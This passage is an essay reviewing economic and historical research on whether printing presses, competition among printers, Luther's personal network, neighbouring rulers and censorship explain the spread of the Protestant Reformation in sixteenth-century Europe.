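Rubin circulated two earlier drafts of *Printing and Protestants* in 2011, with very different headline figures. In the January draft, a press in the city raised the chance of being Protestant in 1560 by 19 percentage points. In the June draft, a press within ten miles raised the chance in 1600 by 57.4 points.

| Version | Area | Measure of printing | Estimates using distance from Mainz |
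|---|---|---|---|
| January 2011 | Holy Roman Empire, wide definition | Press in the city | 33 points in 1530, 19.5 in 1560 |
| June 2011 | Holy Roman Empire, narrower definition | Press within ten miles | 56 to 57 points throughout the century |
| 2012 | Western and central Europe | Press in the city | 52 points in 1530, 44 in 1560, 29 in 1600 |

The versions do not strictly contradict one another, because they address slightly different questions. But nothing in the history of printing explains why the effect fades in two versions and stays level in the third. The conclusion that presses mattered most at the beginning depends on which version one prefers.

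Some of the variation comes from technical choices. The January draft used a different statistical model for the two stages. When Rubin applied that type of model to his 2012 data, the estimate for 1600 became negative, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The January draft's estimate for 1600 is also negative for Europe as a whole. The negative result disappears if Britain and the Low Countries are left out, which Rubin attributes to rulers there imposing or suppressing Protestantism from above.

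The choice of cities matters too. In June 2011 Rubin warned that distance from Mainz only weakly predicted whether a city had its own press, the measure behind the 2012 headline figures. By 2012 distance predicted this strongly enough to pass the usual test. His sample now included every city known to have had a press, along with the cities in a standard survey of European populations. That survey covers places that reached 5,000 people by 1800, so a town that never grew that large could enter the sample only if it had a press. Rubin reports that distance works less well as an instrument without these small printing towns. He argues that they belong in the sample because nearness to Mainz mattered most for small places. But the sample lacks equally small towns without a press, which could exaggerate the link between distance and printing.

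Even the plain regression estimates for 1560 vary, from 8.8 points in January 2011 to 23.1 in June 2011 and 9.4 in 2012. All three are positive, so there is reasonable evidence that cities with presses were more likely to have converted by the middle of the century, but the evidence on how much presses mattered is far weaker.

### Did distance from Mainz affect religion in other ways?

The larger estimates depend on the assumption that distance from Mainz influenced religion only through presses. In the 2012 results, doubling the distance from Mainz lowered a city's chance of being Protestant in 1530 by six or seven percentage points and its chance of having a press by about 13. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the estimate of 52 points. If cities twice as far away were even one point less likely to convert for some other reason, that estimate would be about eight points too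 high.

Other reasons are possible. Mainz is on the Rhine, one of Europe's main trade routes, and close to Frankfurt and its fairs, so merchants and travelling preachers could have brought new ideas to the region without print. Many imperial cities were also in the south-west of the Empire, within fairly easy reach of Mainz.

Rubin replies that he controlled for imperial status, water transport and access to markets. He also found that distance from Mainz did not clearly predict whether a city had imperial status, a bishop, Hanseatic membership or access to water, or how fast its population grew. These checks are useful, but they can miss a modest connection. For example, he had fifteenth-century growth figures for only 135 cities. He also measured distance in straight lines. He would have preferred to use the routes people travelled, but he had no such data for most of the smaller cities.

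Nearness to Wittenberg is less of a worry, because Rubin controlled for it and Wittenberg is about 250 miles from Mainz. In the June 2011 draft he also tried distances from other important cities and found that they did not predict which towns had presses the way distance from Mainz did. This supports his account of how printing spread, but it doesn't rule out other effects of being near Mainz. One of these may have worked against his result, since Mainz was the seat of a powerful archbishop whose influence probably discouraged nearby towns from converting.

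The gap between the two sets of estimates is a reason for caution. If the true effect in 1530 was 52 percentage points and the plain regression found none, characteristics Rubin did not control for must have lowered printing cities' chances of becoming Protestant by about 50 points. It is hard to think of a characteristic with such a large effect, since having a bishop lowered a city's chances by only 16 points in the same calculation.

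Part of the gap may have a more innocent explanation. The instrumental estimate applies to cities where having a press depended on how near they were to Mainz. Cologne or Nuremberg would have attracted printers wherever Gutenberg had lived, but a small town might not have. Perhaps a press made more difference in a small town, which had fewer other sources of news. Even so, a figure for such towns would be a poor guide to European cities in general.

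### Neighbouring cities

Cities also influenced one another. If ten neighbouring towns converted together for a shared reason, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. A regression that treats them as ten separate cases will make its result look more certain than it is. The economist Morgan Kelly has made this objection to historical regressions in general. He generated random data in which nearby places had similar values, and found that regressions on these data often produced seemingly strong relationships between unrelated variables. The objection applies especially to factors that change smoothly across the map, such as distance from Mainz.

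Rubin partly allowed for this by treating cities under the same ruler as related when he calculated his margins of error, which put the 200 cities for 1530 into 102 groups. But each imperial city forms its own group, even if another was nearby.

In January 2011 Rubin had gone further and included a measure of how Protestant each city's surroundings were, giving more weight to large and nearby cities. A one-point increase in this measure raised a city's own chance of being Protestant by 2.5 to 2.8 points. When he left out cities large enough to affect their own surroundings noticeably, the effect of presses in 1530 was no longer statistically significant. He suggested that geography might explain part of the Reformation's early success. In the June draft he moved this measure to an appendix because cities influence their neighbours as well as being influenced by them. That was a fair reason,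 but the 1530 estimate, the largest in the 2012 version, still looks especially uncertain.

### Cities without a press

A city without a press could still get pamphlets from pedlars. Printers also had seventeen years between Rubin's cut-off date and Luther's theses to open new shops, and Wittenberg got its first press in those years. If a city without a press had as many pamphlets as a neighbour with one, comparing the two would show no effect, even if pamphlets had converted both.

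Rubin's estimates therefore measure the effect of having a local press, which may be much smaller than the total effect of printing. He tried to deal with this by counting every city within 10 or 20 miles of a press as having access to cheap print. In 2012 this gave broadly similar results, though with a weaker instrument. But some pamphlets travelled much further, and no comparison between cities can show how many would have converted if nobody had invented printing. Moeller's slogan, "without printing, no Reformation", is about a world without printing, so Rubin's figures can neither confirm nor refute it.

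A local press could also have changed a city in ways that had little to do with Luther's pamphlets. Eisenstein thought that printing raised the standing of middle-class townspeople, who had their own reasons to challenge the Church. Rubin admits that his data cannot fully separate this effect from that of the pamphlets. He found that 43% of the German-speaking cities that printed religious pamphlets between 1517 and 1530 were Protestant in 1530, compared with 30% of those that printed none. But this difference could be due to chance, and it had disappeared by 1600.

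In *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform* (2021), Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini later examined another possible common cause, technical skill. They propose that towns with public mechanical clocks became centres of advanced skills. In the 2019 working-paper version, they estimated that towns with clocks were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500. They again found that presses influenced the adoption of Protestantism, while the effect of clocks was mostly indirect. This makes it less likely that skilled towns simply acquired both presses and Protestantism, although the study is not a fully independent check because Rubin co-wrote it.

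### What the presses printed

The number of presses in a city does not show what they printed. Even Catholic Cologne printed at least 26 religious pamphlets between 1517 and 1530. In a preliminary draft, *New Media and Market Structure*, Dittmar and Seabold (2017) therefore measured the religious content of local printing and asked why some cities printed more Protestant works than others.

They started from a catalogue of almost 300,000 books and pamphlets printed in Europe between 1454 and 1600. For religious works from German-speaking cities, they analysed the titles, which were long and descriptive in this period. They used 459 authors whose religion was known to measure which phrases Protestants and Catholics favoured. "Sermon on the", for instance, was typically Protestant, and "sacrament of the altar" typically Catholic. They then classified the remaining authors by how closely their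 titles resembled those of each side. On the known authors, the method was right 86% of the time.

Titles can mislead, though. Dittmar and Seabold's example of a Catholic title comes from an English book by John Old, printed in Emden, that professes the "true christen catholike olde belefe". Old was a Protestant exile claiming the word "catholic" for his own side. One English example does not undermine the classification of thousands of German and Latin works, but similar individual errors are likely.

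They attribute the differences between cities to competition. Around 40% of the cities with printing had only one firm. A sole printer often depended on the city council for official work, and at first most councils opposed the reformers. If he printed Luther, the council might invite a rival to open a press there. In a city with several firms, usually only one held the council's contracts, so the others had less to lose. They also needed works their competitors did not sell. In Strasbourg, all five major firms printed Protestant works, including the one run by Johann Grüninger, a committed Catholic. The Erfurt printer Johan Knappe published both Luther and the papal decree condemning him.

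Dittmar and Seabold compared 191 German-speaking cities. After controlling for size, location, earlier printing and type of government, they found that cities with at least two printing firms in the decade before the Reformation produced about 240 to 265 more Protestant editions between 1518 and 1554 than cities with one. The result is statistically clear only when they compare cities within the same region. They found almost no difference in the number of Catholic editions.

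### Printers' deaths as chance events

Competition raises the same problem as the presses, because a lively, open-minded city might attract both more printers and more Protestants. Dittmar and Seabold therefore used the deaths of working printers, which changed competition by chance.

A printer's death could open up the local market, and newcomers took advantage. Printers often agreed to limit competition, but these agreements tended to collapse when one of the partners died. Widows and heirs struggled to replace a master printer's skills and contacts, and lawsuits over unsold stock could tie up several firms at once. For each printer who died between 1508 and 1517, about one more firm was active in the city during that decade, after allowing for the number of firms in the decade before. Some of this increase may be replacement, since a firm that closed and the newcomer that took its place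 would both count towards the total.

Dittmar and Seabold used these deaths as an instrument to estimate how having one more firm before the Reformation affected religious printing from 1518 to 1554.

| Effect of one more firm | Protestant works | Catholic works |
|---|---|---|
| Number of editions | +134 | +56 |
| Chance of printing at least 10 editions | +13 points | +22 points |
| Chance of printing at least 25 editions | +14 points | +24 points |
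| Chance of printing at least 50 editions | +18 points | +5 points (not significant) |

Competition increased Protestant output by more than twice as many editions as Catholic output, but it clearly increased both. Dittmar and Seabold say they cannot consistently rule out an equal effect on the two sides. The results suggest that competition produced more religious controversy in general, and that Protestants benefited more because their works sold better. This fits the Leipzig printers' complaints that they could not give their Catholic stock away.

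### From printing to church law

Dittmar and Seabold examined whether cities passed Reformation laws between 1521 and 1554. These laws reformed worship and often set up public schools. They measure official decisions, not private belief. Cities that printed more Protestant works between 1518 and 1521 were more likely to pass one. An increase of one standard deviation in this printing, a typical difference between cities, was associated with a rise of 6 to 9 percentage points in the probability of a law.

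The timing supports the idea that printing came first. Before 1517, the cities that later passed laws had printed much the same religious material as those that did not. The two groups diverged in the 1520s, before most of the laws were passed. In the cities that passed laws, the Protestant share of religious printing rose before the law and then levelled off. But printers responded to local demand. If townspeople already favoured reform, they would have bought Protestant pamphlets first and put pressure on the council later, which would produce the same sequence.

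Dittmar and Seabold describe the 6 to 9 points as a correlation, but they report that their instrument based on printers' deaths also links Protestant printing to later laws. *New media and competition* (2019), a later version of their study, reaffirms this finding. Their figure is far below Rubin's 29 to 52 points, although the comparison is loose because Rubin compared cities with and without a press, while they measured differences in output. A modest effect seems more plausible given how many other things influenced a council's decision.

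### How the Reformation changed printing

Both studies measure printing or competition before Luther because the Reformation soon drew new firms into the trade and led some cities to restrict religious printing. For this reason, Rubin left out all books printed after 1519 in his January 2011 draft.

The most lasting change was in language, and it affected the whole book market, not only pamphlets. *Language, Knowledge and Growth*, by Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, reports that the share of European titles in everyday spoken languages rose from around 30% in 1500 to almost 60% in 1600, and that the shift began immediately after 1517. Where printers used these languages more, the range of authors and subjects also widened.

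In *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire*, the same three economists trace the change within the Empire to the reformers' deliberate use of German. They argue that printing in German allowed a much larger part of the population to buy, write and pass on printed works. A printer in 1560 could therefore sell to readers and publish authors who had been largely excluded from the Latin trade of 1500. Some of the power people attribute to the press in the later religious conflicts came from a reading public that the Reformation had helped create.

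## Personal ties, preachers and rulers

A city's conversion usually took several years, although comparisons between cities treat it as a single event. First, an evangelical preacher got a post in the city, and his supporters pressured the council. The council then held a disputation, a public debate between evangelical and Catholic clergy. Finally, the council, or the prince who ruled the city, abolished the Mass, the central act of Catholic worship.

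### How Zürich changed religion

Zürich was one of the first cities where this happened. Huldrych Zwingli became preacher at its main church in January 1519. During Lent in 1522, some of his supporters broke the Church's fasting rules by eating sausages at the house of the printer Christoph Froschauer. Zwingli defended them in a sermon, which Froschauer printed.

The council called a disputation for 29 January 1523 and ruled that the speakers must argue in German and from Scripture, which suited Zwingli. About six hundred people came, and the council decided that day that he could go on preaching. A second disputation in October dealt with religious images and the Mass. The council then acted slowly, removing the images from the churches in June 1524 and abolishing the Mass only in April 1525, six years after Zwingli arrived.

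Other Swiss cities adopted the Reformation later. Holenstein (2009), in *Reformation und Konfessionalisierung in der Geschichtsforschung der Deutschschweiz*, dates official adoption to 1525 in St Gallen, 1528 in Bern and 1529 in Basel and Schaffhausen. All these decisions came after German pamphlet production had peaked. Most of the rural cantons of central Switzerland decided early to stay Catholic.

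Councils could make such decisions because German town law gave cities the right to govern themselves (Wurpts, Corcoran and Pfaff 2018, *Diffusion of Protestantism in Northern Europe*). They also had worldly reasons to listen to the evangelicals. The Reformation appealed to many townspeople because they wanted to end the clergy's tax exemptions, bring everyone under one legal code and weaken the leading families' hold on the council (Becker, Hsiao and colleagues 2020, *Multiplex Network Ties and the Spatial Diffusion of Radical Innovations*).

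Most imperial cities accepted the Reformation, at least for a time. The economist Cantoni (2011) lists 43 of the larger ones in *Adopting a New Religion*, and 36 of these were Protestant in 1600.

### Two towns on Lake Constance

Konstanz and Überlingen are eight miles apart, on opposite sides of Lake Constance. Both were imperial cities, with about 4,000 and 3,000 inhabitants, and neither had a press in 1500. Konstanz became Protestant and Überlingen did not, even though Konstanz was the seat of a bishop, which should have made it harder to convert.

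Becker and colleagues attribute the difference between Konstanz and Überlingen to personal contact with Luther. He exchanged two sets of letters with people in Konstanz before 1523, and five students from the city enrolled at Wittenberg after 1517. One of them, Thomas Blarer, arrived in 1520 and helped burn the papal decree against Luther. He went home in 1523, joined a circle of reformers and won a seat on the council in 1525. Konstanz adopted the Reformation in 1527 and drove out the bishop. Überlingen had no letters from Luther and sent no students to Wittenberg. It burned his books in 1521 and arrested visiting Lutheran preachers.

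Comparing two towns can't prove much. Konstanz also bordered the Swiss Confederation, where Zwingli's movement was spreading, and its citizens may have had their own quarrels with a bishop who lived among them. Becker and colleagues needed data on many more cities to find out whether the pattern was general.

### Reconstructing Luther's network

They collected records of three kinds of contact from before 1523, when cities first formally adopted the reforms. The first was the 152 surviving letters that Luther sent to people outside Wittenberg and Erfurt, where he had lived. The second was his journeys, taken from a register of his known activities, and the third was the home towns of students who enrolled at Wittenberg between 1517 and 1522. They then checked which of 300 cities in the Empire were Protestant in 1530.

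| Contact with Luther before 1523 | Protestant in 1530, cities with contact | Protestant in 1530, cities without | Raw gap | Gap after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from Luther | 46% | 17% | 29 points | 13.6 points |
| Visit by Luther | 50% | 16% | 34 points | 18.6 points |
| Students at Wittenberg | 38% | 7% | 31 points | 9.7 points |
| Any of these | 36% | 6% | 30 points | 12.4 points |

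A 2025 RFBerlin press release, *Luther's network of relationships was crucial to the early spread of the Reformation*, gives only the raw gaps, which are large. They shrink by about half or more once the comparison allows for size, location, type of government, universities, bishops and distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, though all four remain statistically significant. Adding each city's position on the trade routes, which was possible for 263 cities, makes the estimate for letters too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but the estimates for visits and students remain statistically significant.

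Luther wrote to only about thirty cities and visited about thirty, so the estimates for letters and visits depend on a few cases. About 40% of the cities sent at least one student to Wittenberg. Student enrolments also provide the best check on the argument. Those between 1512 and 1516 do not predict conversion, as they should if Wittenberg had simply attracted students from places already inclined to reform. However, this check does not rule out that towns where Luther was already popular sent more students after 1517.

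In an earlier study, *Structure and Dynamics of Religious Insurgency* (2012), Kim and Pfaff described students as a bridge between the universities and the cities. They followed cities with at least 2,000 people from 1523 to 1545 and counted students at both Catholic and evangelical universities. Cities more exposed to evangelical ideas through their students were more likely to institute the Reformation. Steven Pfaff worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent, but the result fits Scribner's finding that most preachers were young and had been to university.

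### What happened to the effect of presses?

Becker and colleagues controlled for whether a city had a press by 1500 and for whether, or how often, it printed Luther's works. But they do not report the coefficients for these controls, so readers cannot tell whether the effect of presses shrank once the models included Luther's contacts. They write that printing cannot explain which places converted early, but their published results support a narrower claim, that personal contact made a difference among cities with similar printing.

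In Cantoni's comparison of 249 cities, those with a press by 1517 were 10 percentage points *less* likely to be Protestant in 1600, after all his controls. The 95% range is wide, from 32 points less likely to 12 points more likely. It just includes Rubin's plain estimate for the same year, 11 points more likely, but not the 29 points from Rubin's instrumental method, which Cantoni did not use.

### Simulating the spread

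A regression cannot easily show chain reactions, in which one city converts and then influences its neighbours. Oldenburg, for example, had no direct contact with Luther. In 1528 a theologian trained at Wittenberg came from Bremen, Oldenburg's main trading partner, to lead the campaign for reform. The council abolished the Mass soon afterwards.

Becker and colleagues therefore built a computer model of 328 cities connected by trade routes, of which 68 were Protestant by 1530. Each simulation began with Wittenberg and six cities near it already converted, and it could spread the Reformation in two ways:

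- Along trade routes, a city converted once two of its neighbours had. The idea is that changing religion was dangerous, so cities waited for company. In Broadstreet's *Networks in History*, Rubin explains that a town whose neighbours have converted will at least have allies.
- Through Luther's network, each city that had contact with him converted with a fixed probability.

| Simulation | Chance that contact with Luther converts a city | Average number of Protestant cities |
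|---|---|---|
| Trade routes only | – | 7 |
| Luther's network only | 32% | 42 |
| Luther's network only | 56% | 69 |
| Both | 32% | 69 |
| Actual number in 1530 | – | 68 |

With trade routes alone, the Reformation never left the first seven cities, because Wittenberg was too isolated. Luther's network alone could reach the right total, but only if 56% of his contacts led to conversion. In reality, 36% of the cities in contact with him converted, and some of those would presumably have done so anyway. With trade routes and Luther's network together, a conversion rate of 32% was enough. Luther's contacts started the Reformation in scattered places, and it then spread along trade routes to nearby cities.

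The match with the real total is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers tried different rates and 32% was the one that fitted. The finding that neither mechanism worked alone under reasonable assumptions is more useful, but it also depends on what the model leaves out. The model has no pamphlets, which could also have reached distant cities without passing through the towns between, and it gives Zürich no movement of its own. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations support but do not prove a causal interpretation.

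The model also leaves out opposition. A follow-up study, *Competing social influence in contested diffusion* (Becker, Pfaff and colleagues, 2023), added the network of Desiderius Erasmus, the most famous scholar in northern Europe, who wanted to reform the Church but opposed breaking with Rome. Luther's network was again strongly associated with the spread of the Reformation, while Erasmus's was associated with its suppression. Becker and colleagues compare the effect to fire-fighting, because opponents held the movement back only after it had started to spread. Erasmus was also one of the most widely printed authors of his time, so both sides could use the press.

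### Princes who followed their neighbours

Most people in the Empire lived under a prince, not a city council. Princes generally acted later than cities and had more to fear, because the emperor might send troops to restore Catholicism. He did sometimes intervene, as in 1543, when he made the duke of Jülich-Kleve-Berg give up plans to turn Protestant.

Cantoni argues that a prince was safer if his neighbours had already converted, since they might help to defend him. To test this, he measured how Protestant each territory's surroundings were, giving nearby territories more weight:

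surrounding Protestantism = (sum of 1/distance to each Protestant territory) ÷ (sum of 1/distance to every other territory)

If the only other territories were a Protestant one 50 km away and a Catholic one 200 km away, the measure would be (1/50) ÷ (1/50 + 1/200), or 0.8. Among 74 territories, not counting imperial cities, a rise of 0.2 in this measure made a ruler about 15 to 17 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in the next period.

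Three further results favour Cantoni's explanation over the possibility that neighbouring princes simply had similar reasons to convert. Neighbours' later conversions did not predict a prince's choice. Large territories, which could defend themselves, were less influenced by their neighbours than small ones. The influence was strongest in the 1530s, when the law offered little protection, although the estimates for single periods are imprecise.

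| Period | Legal position of Protestant rulers | Territories converting |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1532 | Uncertain; Luther's teaching banned by the Edict of Worms | 13 |
| 1533 to about 1540 | Edict suspended by the Peace of Nuremberg | 11 |
| About 1540 to 1548 | Guarantees renewed, until the emperor's victory in the Schmalkaldic War | 7 |
| 1549–1555 | Compromise creed imposed, then abandoned | 3 |
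| 1556–1600 | Free choice under the Peace of Augsburg | 7 |
| Never | | 33 |

A larger study by Roller, Schweitzer and Strohm (2024), *The Role of Neighbourhood Relations in Confessionalisation*, supports Cantoni. It followed 262 territories and compared the influence of neighbours with seven factors that historians have proposed. The influence of neighbours explained conversion best, and again mattered most to weak territories.

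### The Ottoman threat and church property

The emperor's conflict with the Ottomans gave the princes time. The economist Murat Iyigun argued in *Luther and Suleyman* (2008) that the Ottoman advance into central Europe drew Catholic troops and money away from the fight against Luther's movement. The Ottomans besieged Vienna in 1529 and invaded again in 1532. Charles V needed the Protestant princes' help, so in 1532 he agreed to the Peace of Nuremberg. He suspended the Edict of Worms and halted the cases against Protestants in the Empire's highest court. The Ottoman threat helps to explain why the Reformation survived its first decades, but not why only some princes converted, since it distracted the emperor from all of them.

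Greed is an older explanation. A prince who broke with Rome could seize monasteries and their lands, and stop sending money to the pope. But the local nobility often demanded a share, and much of the income paid for the new church. If church property was the main motive, places with more of it should have converted more often. Cantoni found that cities with more monasteries per head were, if anything, less likely to convert, and the difference disappeared once he controlled for other factors. This is only a rough test, because he counted monasteries near cities and did not measure the wealth a prince stood to gain. Church property may well have tempted individual rulers, but it does not explain the overall pattern.

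### Rivals to printing, or later steps?

Personal ties and presses are competing explanations only for which cities converted first, and on that question the evidence for personal ties is stronger. Contact with Luther raised a city's chances of being Protestant in 1530 by roughly 10 to 19 percentage points, while Rubin's estimates of the effect of presses for that year vary widely.

The Reformation could still have depended on printing. Pamphlets had reached almost everywhere. Überlingen, for example, had Luther's books by 1521, when it burned them. Cantoni found no relation between a city's distance from Wittenberg and the date of its first Protestant preacher. Because nearly every city had pamphlets, their presence cannot explain why some cities converted and others did not.

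Students and preachers are better seen as a later step in a process that printing helped to start. When Blarer enrolled at Wittenberg in 1520, Luther was already the most printed author in Germany, and Luther's fame probably attracted many of the students who came after 1517. If so, part of the effect that Becker and colleagues attribute to personal ties began with print. Nobody has measured how large that part is, which would require evidence of why the students chose Wittenberg.

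Pamphlets could create supporters who put pressure on a council or prince, but they could not keep the emperor's army away. Antwerp, Amsterdam and Utrecht all had ties to Luther, yet none adopted the Reformation in these years, because the Habsburg government of the Low Countries censored Lutheran books and arrested or executed preachers. Rulers had even more control after 1555. Cantoni found that by 1600 few cities differed in religion from the territory they belonged to, so a local press could have a lasting effect only if the ruler accepted the result or could not reverse it. Konstanz lost its independence after the Schmalkaldic War, and its new Habsburg rulers made it Catholic again, two decades after the council had driven out the bishop.

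## Revolt before printing, and printing without revolt

Pamphlets reached nearly every German city, so comparing the cities cannot show what would have happened without printing. Other times and places are a better test. The Hussites, a religious movement in Bohemia, broke with Rome before Gutenberg's press, while Venice had many presses and stayed Catholic.

### The Hussites of Bohemia

Jan Hus preached in Czech at Prague's Bethlehem Chapel, which held about three thousand people. He attacked the wealth of the clergy and, in 1412, the sale of indulgences. Many of his ideas came from John Wyclif, an Oxford theologian who died in 1384. Czech students had copied Wyclif's works by hand in England and carried them home. In 1415 a general council of the Church at Konstanz condemned Hus as a heretic and had him burned.

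More than 450 nobles from Bohemia and neighbouring Moravia put their seals to a protest. Hus's followers began giving lay people wine as well as bread at communion, although the Church reserved the wine for priests. In July 1419 a crowd in Prague threw several town councillors out of a window. The king died soon after, and the Hussites refused to accept his heir, Sigismund, whom they blamed for Hus's death. They defeated five crusades between 1420 and 1431. The main fighting ended in 1434, when moderate Hussites joined the Catholics and destroyed the radicals' army at Lipany.

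The moderates gained much from the settlement. In 1436 the Church allowed communion with wine in Bohemia and Moravia, and nobles and towns kept much of the church land they had taken. The Hussites ran their own church, to which most Bohemians belonged by Luther's time. In 1485 they agreed a peace with Bohemia's Catholics, seventy years before the Peace of Augsburg. Their church lasted until the Habsburgs suppressed it in the 1620s.

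They did all this with sermons, songs, handwritten texts and pictures. Nicholas of Dresden, a German teacher in Prague, paired an image of Christ carrying his cross with one of the pope on horseback, and Hussites carried such pictures in processions. Cranach drew the same contrast in his woodcuts a century later.

But the movement had limits. The main Hussite church kept the Mass and still needed Catholic bishops to ordain its priests. The Hussites sent manifestos to foreign cities and raided as far as the Baltic, but they won few lasting converts outside the Czech lands. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) cites Louise Holborn's 1942 argument that the Hussites failed partly because they lacked the means to spread Hus's ideas.

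Holborn's argument is plausible but hard to separate from other explanations. The Hussites preached mainly in Czech, and many of their German-speaking neighbours saw them as enemies. After the king gave Czechs control of Prague's university in 1409, most of the German teachers and students left, and many of them founded a rival university in Leipzig. Printing also reached Bohemia in the 1470s, and a Prague press printed a complete Czech Bible in 1488. The Hussites had some forty years to print for foreign readers before Luther, but by then they were an established church with little interest in starting revolts abroad.

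The history of Hus's main book, *On the Church*, is better evidence for Holborn's argument. Hus finished it in 1413. Luther lived about 150 miles from Prague but obtained the book only in 1519, when Bohemian sympathisers sent him a copy. A printer in Alsace published it the next year. Luther wrote that he and his friends had all been Hussites without knowing it.

### The English Lollards

Wyclif's followers in England, known as Lollards, also relied on handwriting. They had plenty of texts. About 250 manuscripts of their English Bible survive, more than of any other work in Middle English. But Parliament authorised the burning of heretics in 1401, and in 1414 Henry V easily put down a rising led by the Lollard knight Sir John Oldcastle. The Lollards then lost their support among the gentry, and survived only as small, secretive groups until the 1520s.

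Lollards and Hussites read many of the same works and both copied them by hand, so printing cannot explain why only the Hussites won. Political protection is a better explanation. Hussite nobles and towns could raise armies, and the Bohemian crown was in dispute, whereas the Lollards faced a strong king.

### Why Venice stayed Catholic

Venice had many presses but no Reformation. A printer from Mainz set up the first press there in 1469. According to Comino, Galasso and Graziano (2024), in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, the city came to produce about three-quarters of Italy's books and almost half of Europe's. The European share looks far too high. About 68,000 Italian editions survive from the sixteenth century, and three-quarters of that is 51,000, less than a fifth of the European total in the catalogue Dittmar and Seabold used. Even so, Venice was one of the largest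 printing centres in Europe.

Censorship does not explain why Venice stayed Catholic in the first thirty years after Luther's theses. The Venetian government was on good terms with England and the Lutheran princes, and it mostly ignored the pope's requests to act against heretical books. Evangelical works were clearly available, and some sold well, including *The Benefit of Christ's Death*, an Italian tract published in Venice in 1543. Pier Paolo Vergerio, a bishop who later became a Protestant, claimed that it sold 40,000 copies, though he may have exaggerated.

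The market probably explains part of the difference. Ada Palmer argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird* that Venice suited printers because of its shipping. A printer had to pay for a whole edition's paper before selling any copies, and few towns had enough buyers for hundreds of copies of one book. In Venice he could give ten copies to each of thirty captains sailing to different cities. Printers with customers across Catholic Europe had good reason to produce classics, law books and liturgy, and less reason than a printer in Augsburg to rely on a German religious quarrel for sales.

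Politics probably mattered more. Townspeople in many German cities could press for reform through their guilds, but ordinary Venetians had few ways to force a break with Rome on the closed group of noble families that governed them. Those families had less to gain from a break because they already chose the city's patriarch, its highest churchman.

Venice's government changed its policy for diplomatic reasons. In 1547 Charles V defeated the Lutheran princes in the Schmalkaldic War, and Henry VIII of England died. Venice now needed the goodwill of the pope and the emperor, partly because of the Ottoman threat, so it set up a new court for heresy. Officials burned 1,400 books in public in 1548. Publishers blocked the lists of banned books drafted in 1549 and 1554, but in 1559 the government agreed to enforce the pope's new list. From 1569 inspectors could search shops and warehouses, and they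 confiscated thousands of books over the next two years. They also checked imports at the customs house.

The court heard 101 cases against the book trade between 1547 and 1585, fewer than three a year. It usually imposed smaller fines than the 50 to 100 ducats the law allowed. Losing stock could cost a printer much more. When Venice burned copies of the Talmud in 1553, the printer Giustiniani lost about 24,000 ducats' worth, according to his son. Paul Grendler, the leading historian of the subject, concluded that the Inquisition and the state together kept Protestant literature away from all but a few Italians. *The Benefit of Christ's Death* became so rare that scholars thought it lost until a copy turned up in Cambridge in the nineteenth century.

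Comino and colleagues measured the effect on the trade by comparing Venetian publishing families. Before 1547, some had printed many books that later appeared on a list of banned works, while others had printed few or none. After 1559, the output of the families that had printed many fell by about 50% relative to the rest. A comparison with German and Swiss publishers suggests that about half of this gap came from those families printing less, and the other half from their competitors printing more.

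The sharpest fall was in Italian literature, not religion. This is good evidence that the policing hurt publishers, but little evidence on whether it stopped a Reformation, which had not happened in the previous thirty years either.

### Was Germany the exception?

Pettegree and Hall based their doubts about the German pattern on a survey of publishing across Europe. They found that the structure of the book trade varied greatly between regions, and that this helped or hindered the printing of controversial works. They then examined France in detail and found that it differed from Germany "in almost every particular". They concluded that print and Protestantism had no natural affinity.

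Unlike the Empire, France had only two main printing centres, Paris and Lyon, and both were under one king. After protesters posted placards against the Mass in 1534, Francis I briefly banned all printing. French Protestants came to rely heavily on presses in Geneva, beyond his reach. French Catholics later proved effective pamphleteers themselves.

Catholics elsewhere also made good use of the press. Christophe Plantin of Antwerp published more than forty editions of a single approved prayer book, according to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*. The Catholic Herald's *The Index of Prohibited Books* points out that Church authorities approved Catholic translations of the Bible in countries where readers would otherwise have used Protestant ones, though not in Italy, Spain or Portugal.

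Scandinavia is a different kind of exception, because it had a Reformation with very few presses. The king of Denmark made Norway officially Lutheran in 1537, but Norway had no press until 1643. Finland, then under Swedish rule, also became Lutheran about a century before it had a press. Both countries used imported books, so their Reformations still involved print, but they show that a ruler could convert a country without a pamphlet campaign there.

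### Licences, bans and indexes

Authorities could control printing by requiring printers to get approval before publishing, or by banning a book afterwards and punishing the people who sold or owned it.

The Church tried prior approval of books long before Luther. In 1479 the pope authorised the University of Cologne to penalise people who printed or sold heretical books. In 1501 another pope told bishops to supervise printers in Cologne, Mainz, Trier and Magdeburg, and in 1515 Leo X extended the examination of new books to the whole Church. These rules depended on local support. Cologne stayed Catholic, but Magdeburg turned Lutheran in 1524 despite the order of 1501. Spain enforced licensing more consistently, under a royal law of 1502. Spanish presses never published more than one of the ten leading Protestant authors in any five-year period.

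In the Empire, the Diet followed the Edict of Worms with general rules for printers. From 1529 officials were supposed to examine books before printing, and from 1530 printers had to put their name and town on them. The Diet still left enforcement to princes and city councils, and evangelical councils censored books, as Catholic rulers did. In 1527 the council of Nuremberg, by then an evangelical city, confiscated an attack on the papacy with verses by Hans Sachs because it did not want to provoke the emperor, and told Sachs to stick to making shoes.

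An index was a systematic list of banned authors and books. The University of Paris issued the first formal one in 1544, according to the University of Notre Dame's history of the Inquisition. Louvain, in the Low Countries, followed in 1546. The first Roman Index, in 1559, condemned about a thousand works. More than half contained nothing against religion but were banned because their authors had left the Catholic faith. A revised version of 1564 added general rules, including a ban on obscene books, but did not define obscenity. Most of France and Germany never accepted the Roman lists, while Spain and Portugal drew up their own.

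### Did the indexes work?

Becker and colleagues tested the effect of the indexes with a method called difference-in-differences. (Sascha Becker also worked on the study of Luther's network, but this is a separate project.) They compared how often printers in each city published authors on a given index and authors not on it, in the decades before and after it appeared. Any decline shared by both groups cancels out, and any extra fall among the banned authors is the estimated effect of the index. The main tests cover cities within 500 km of the place that issued the index, for the thirty years before and the thirty years after.

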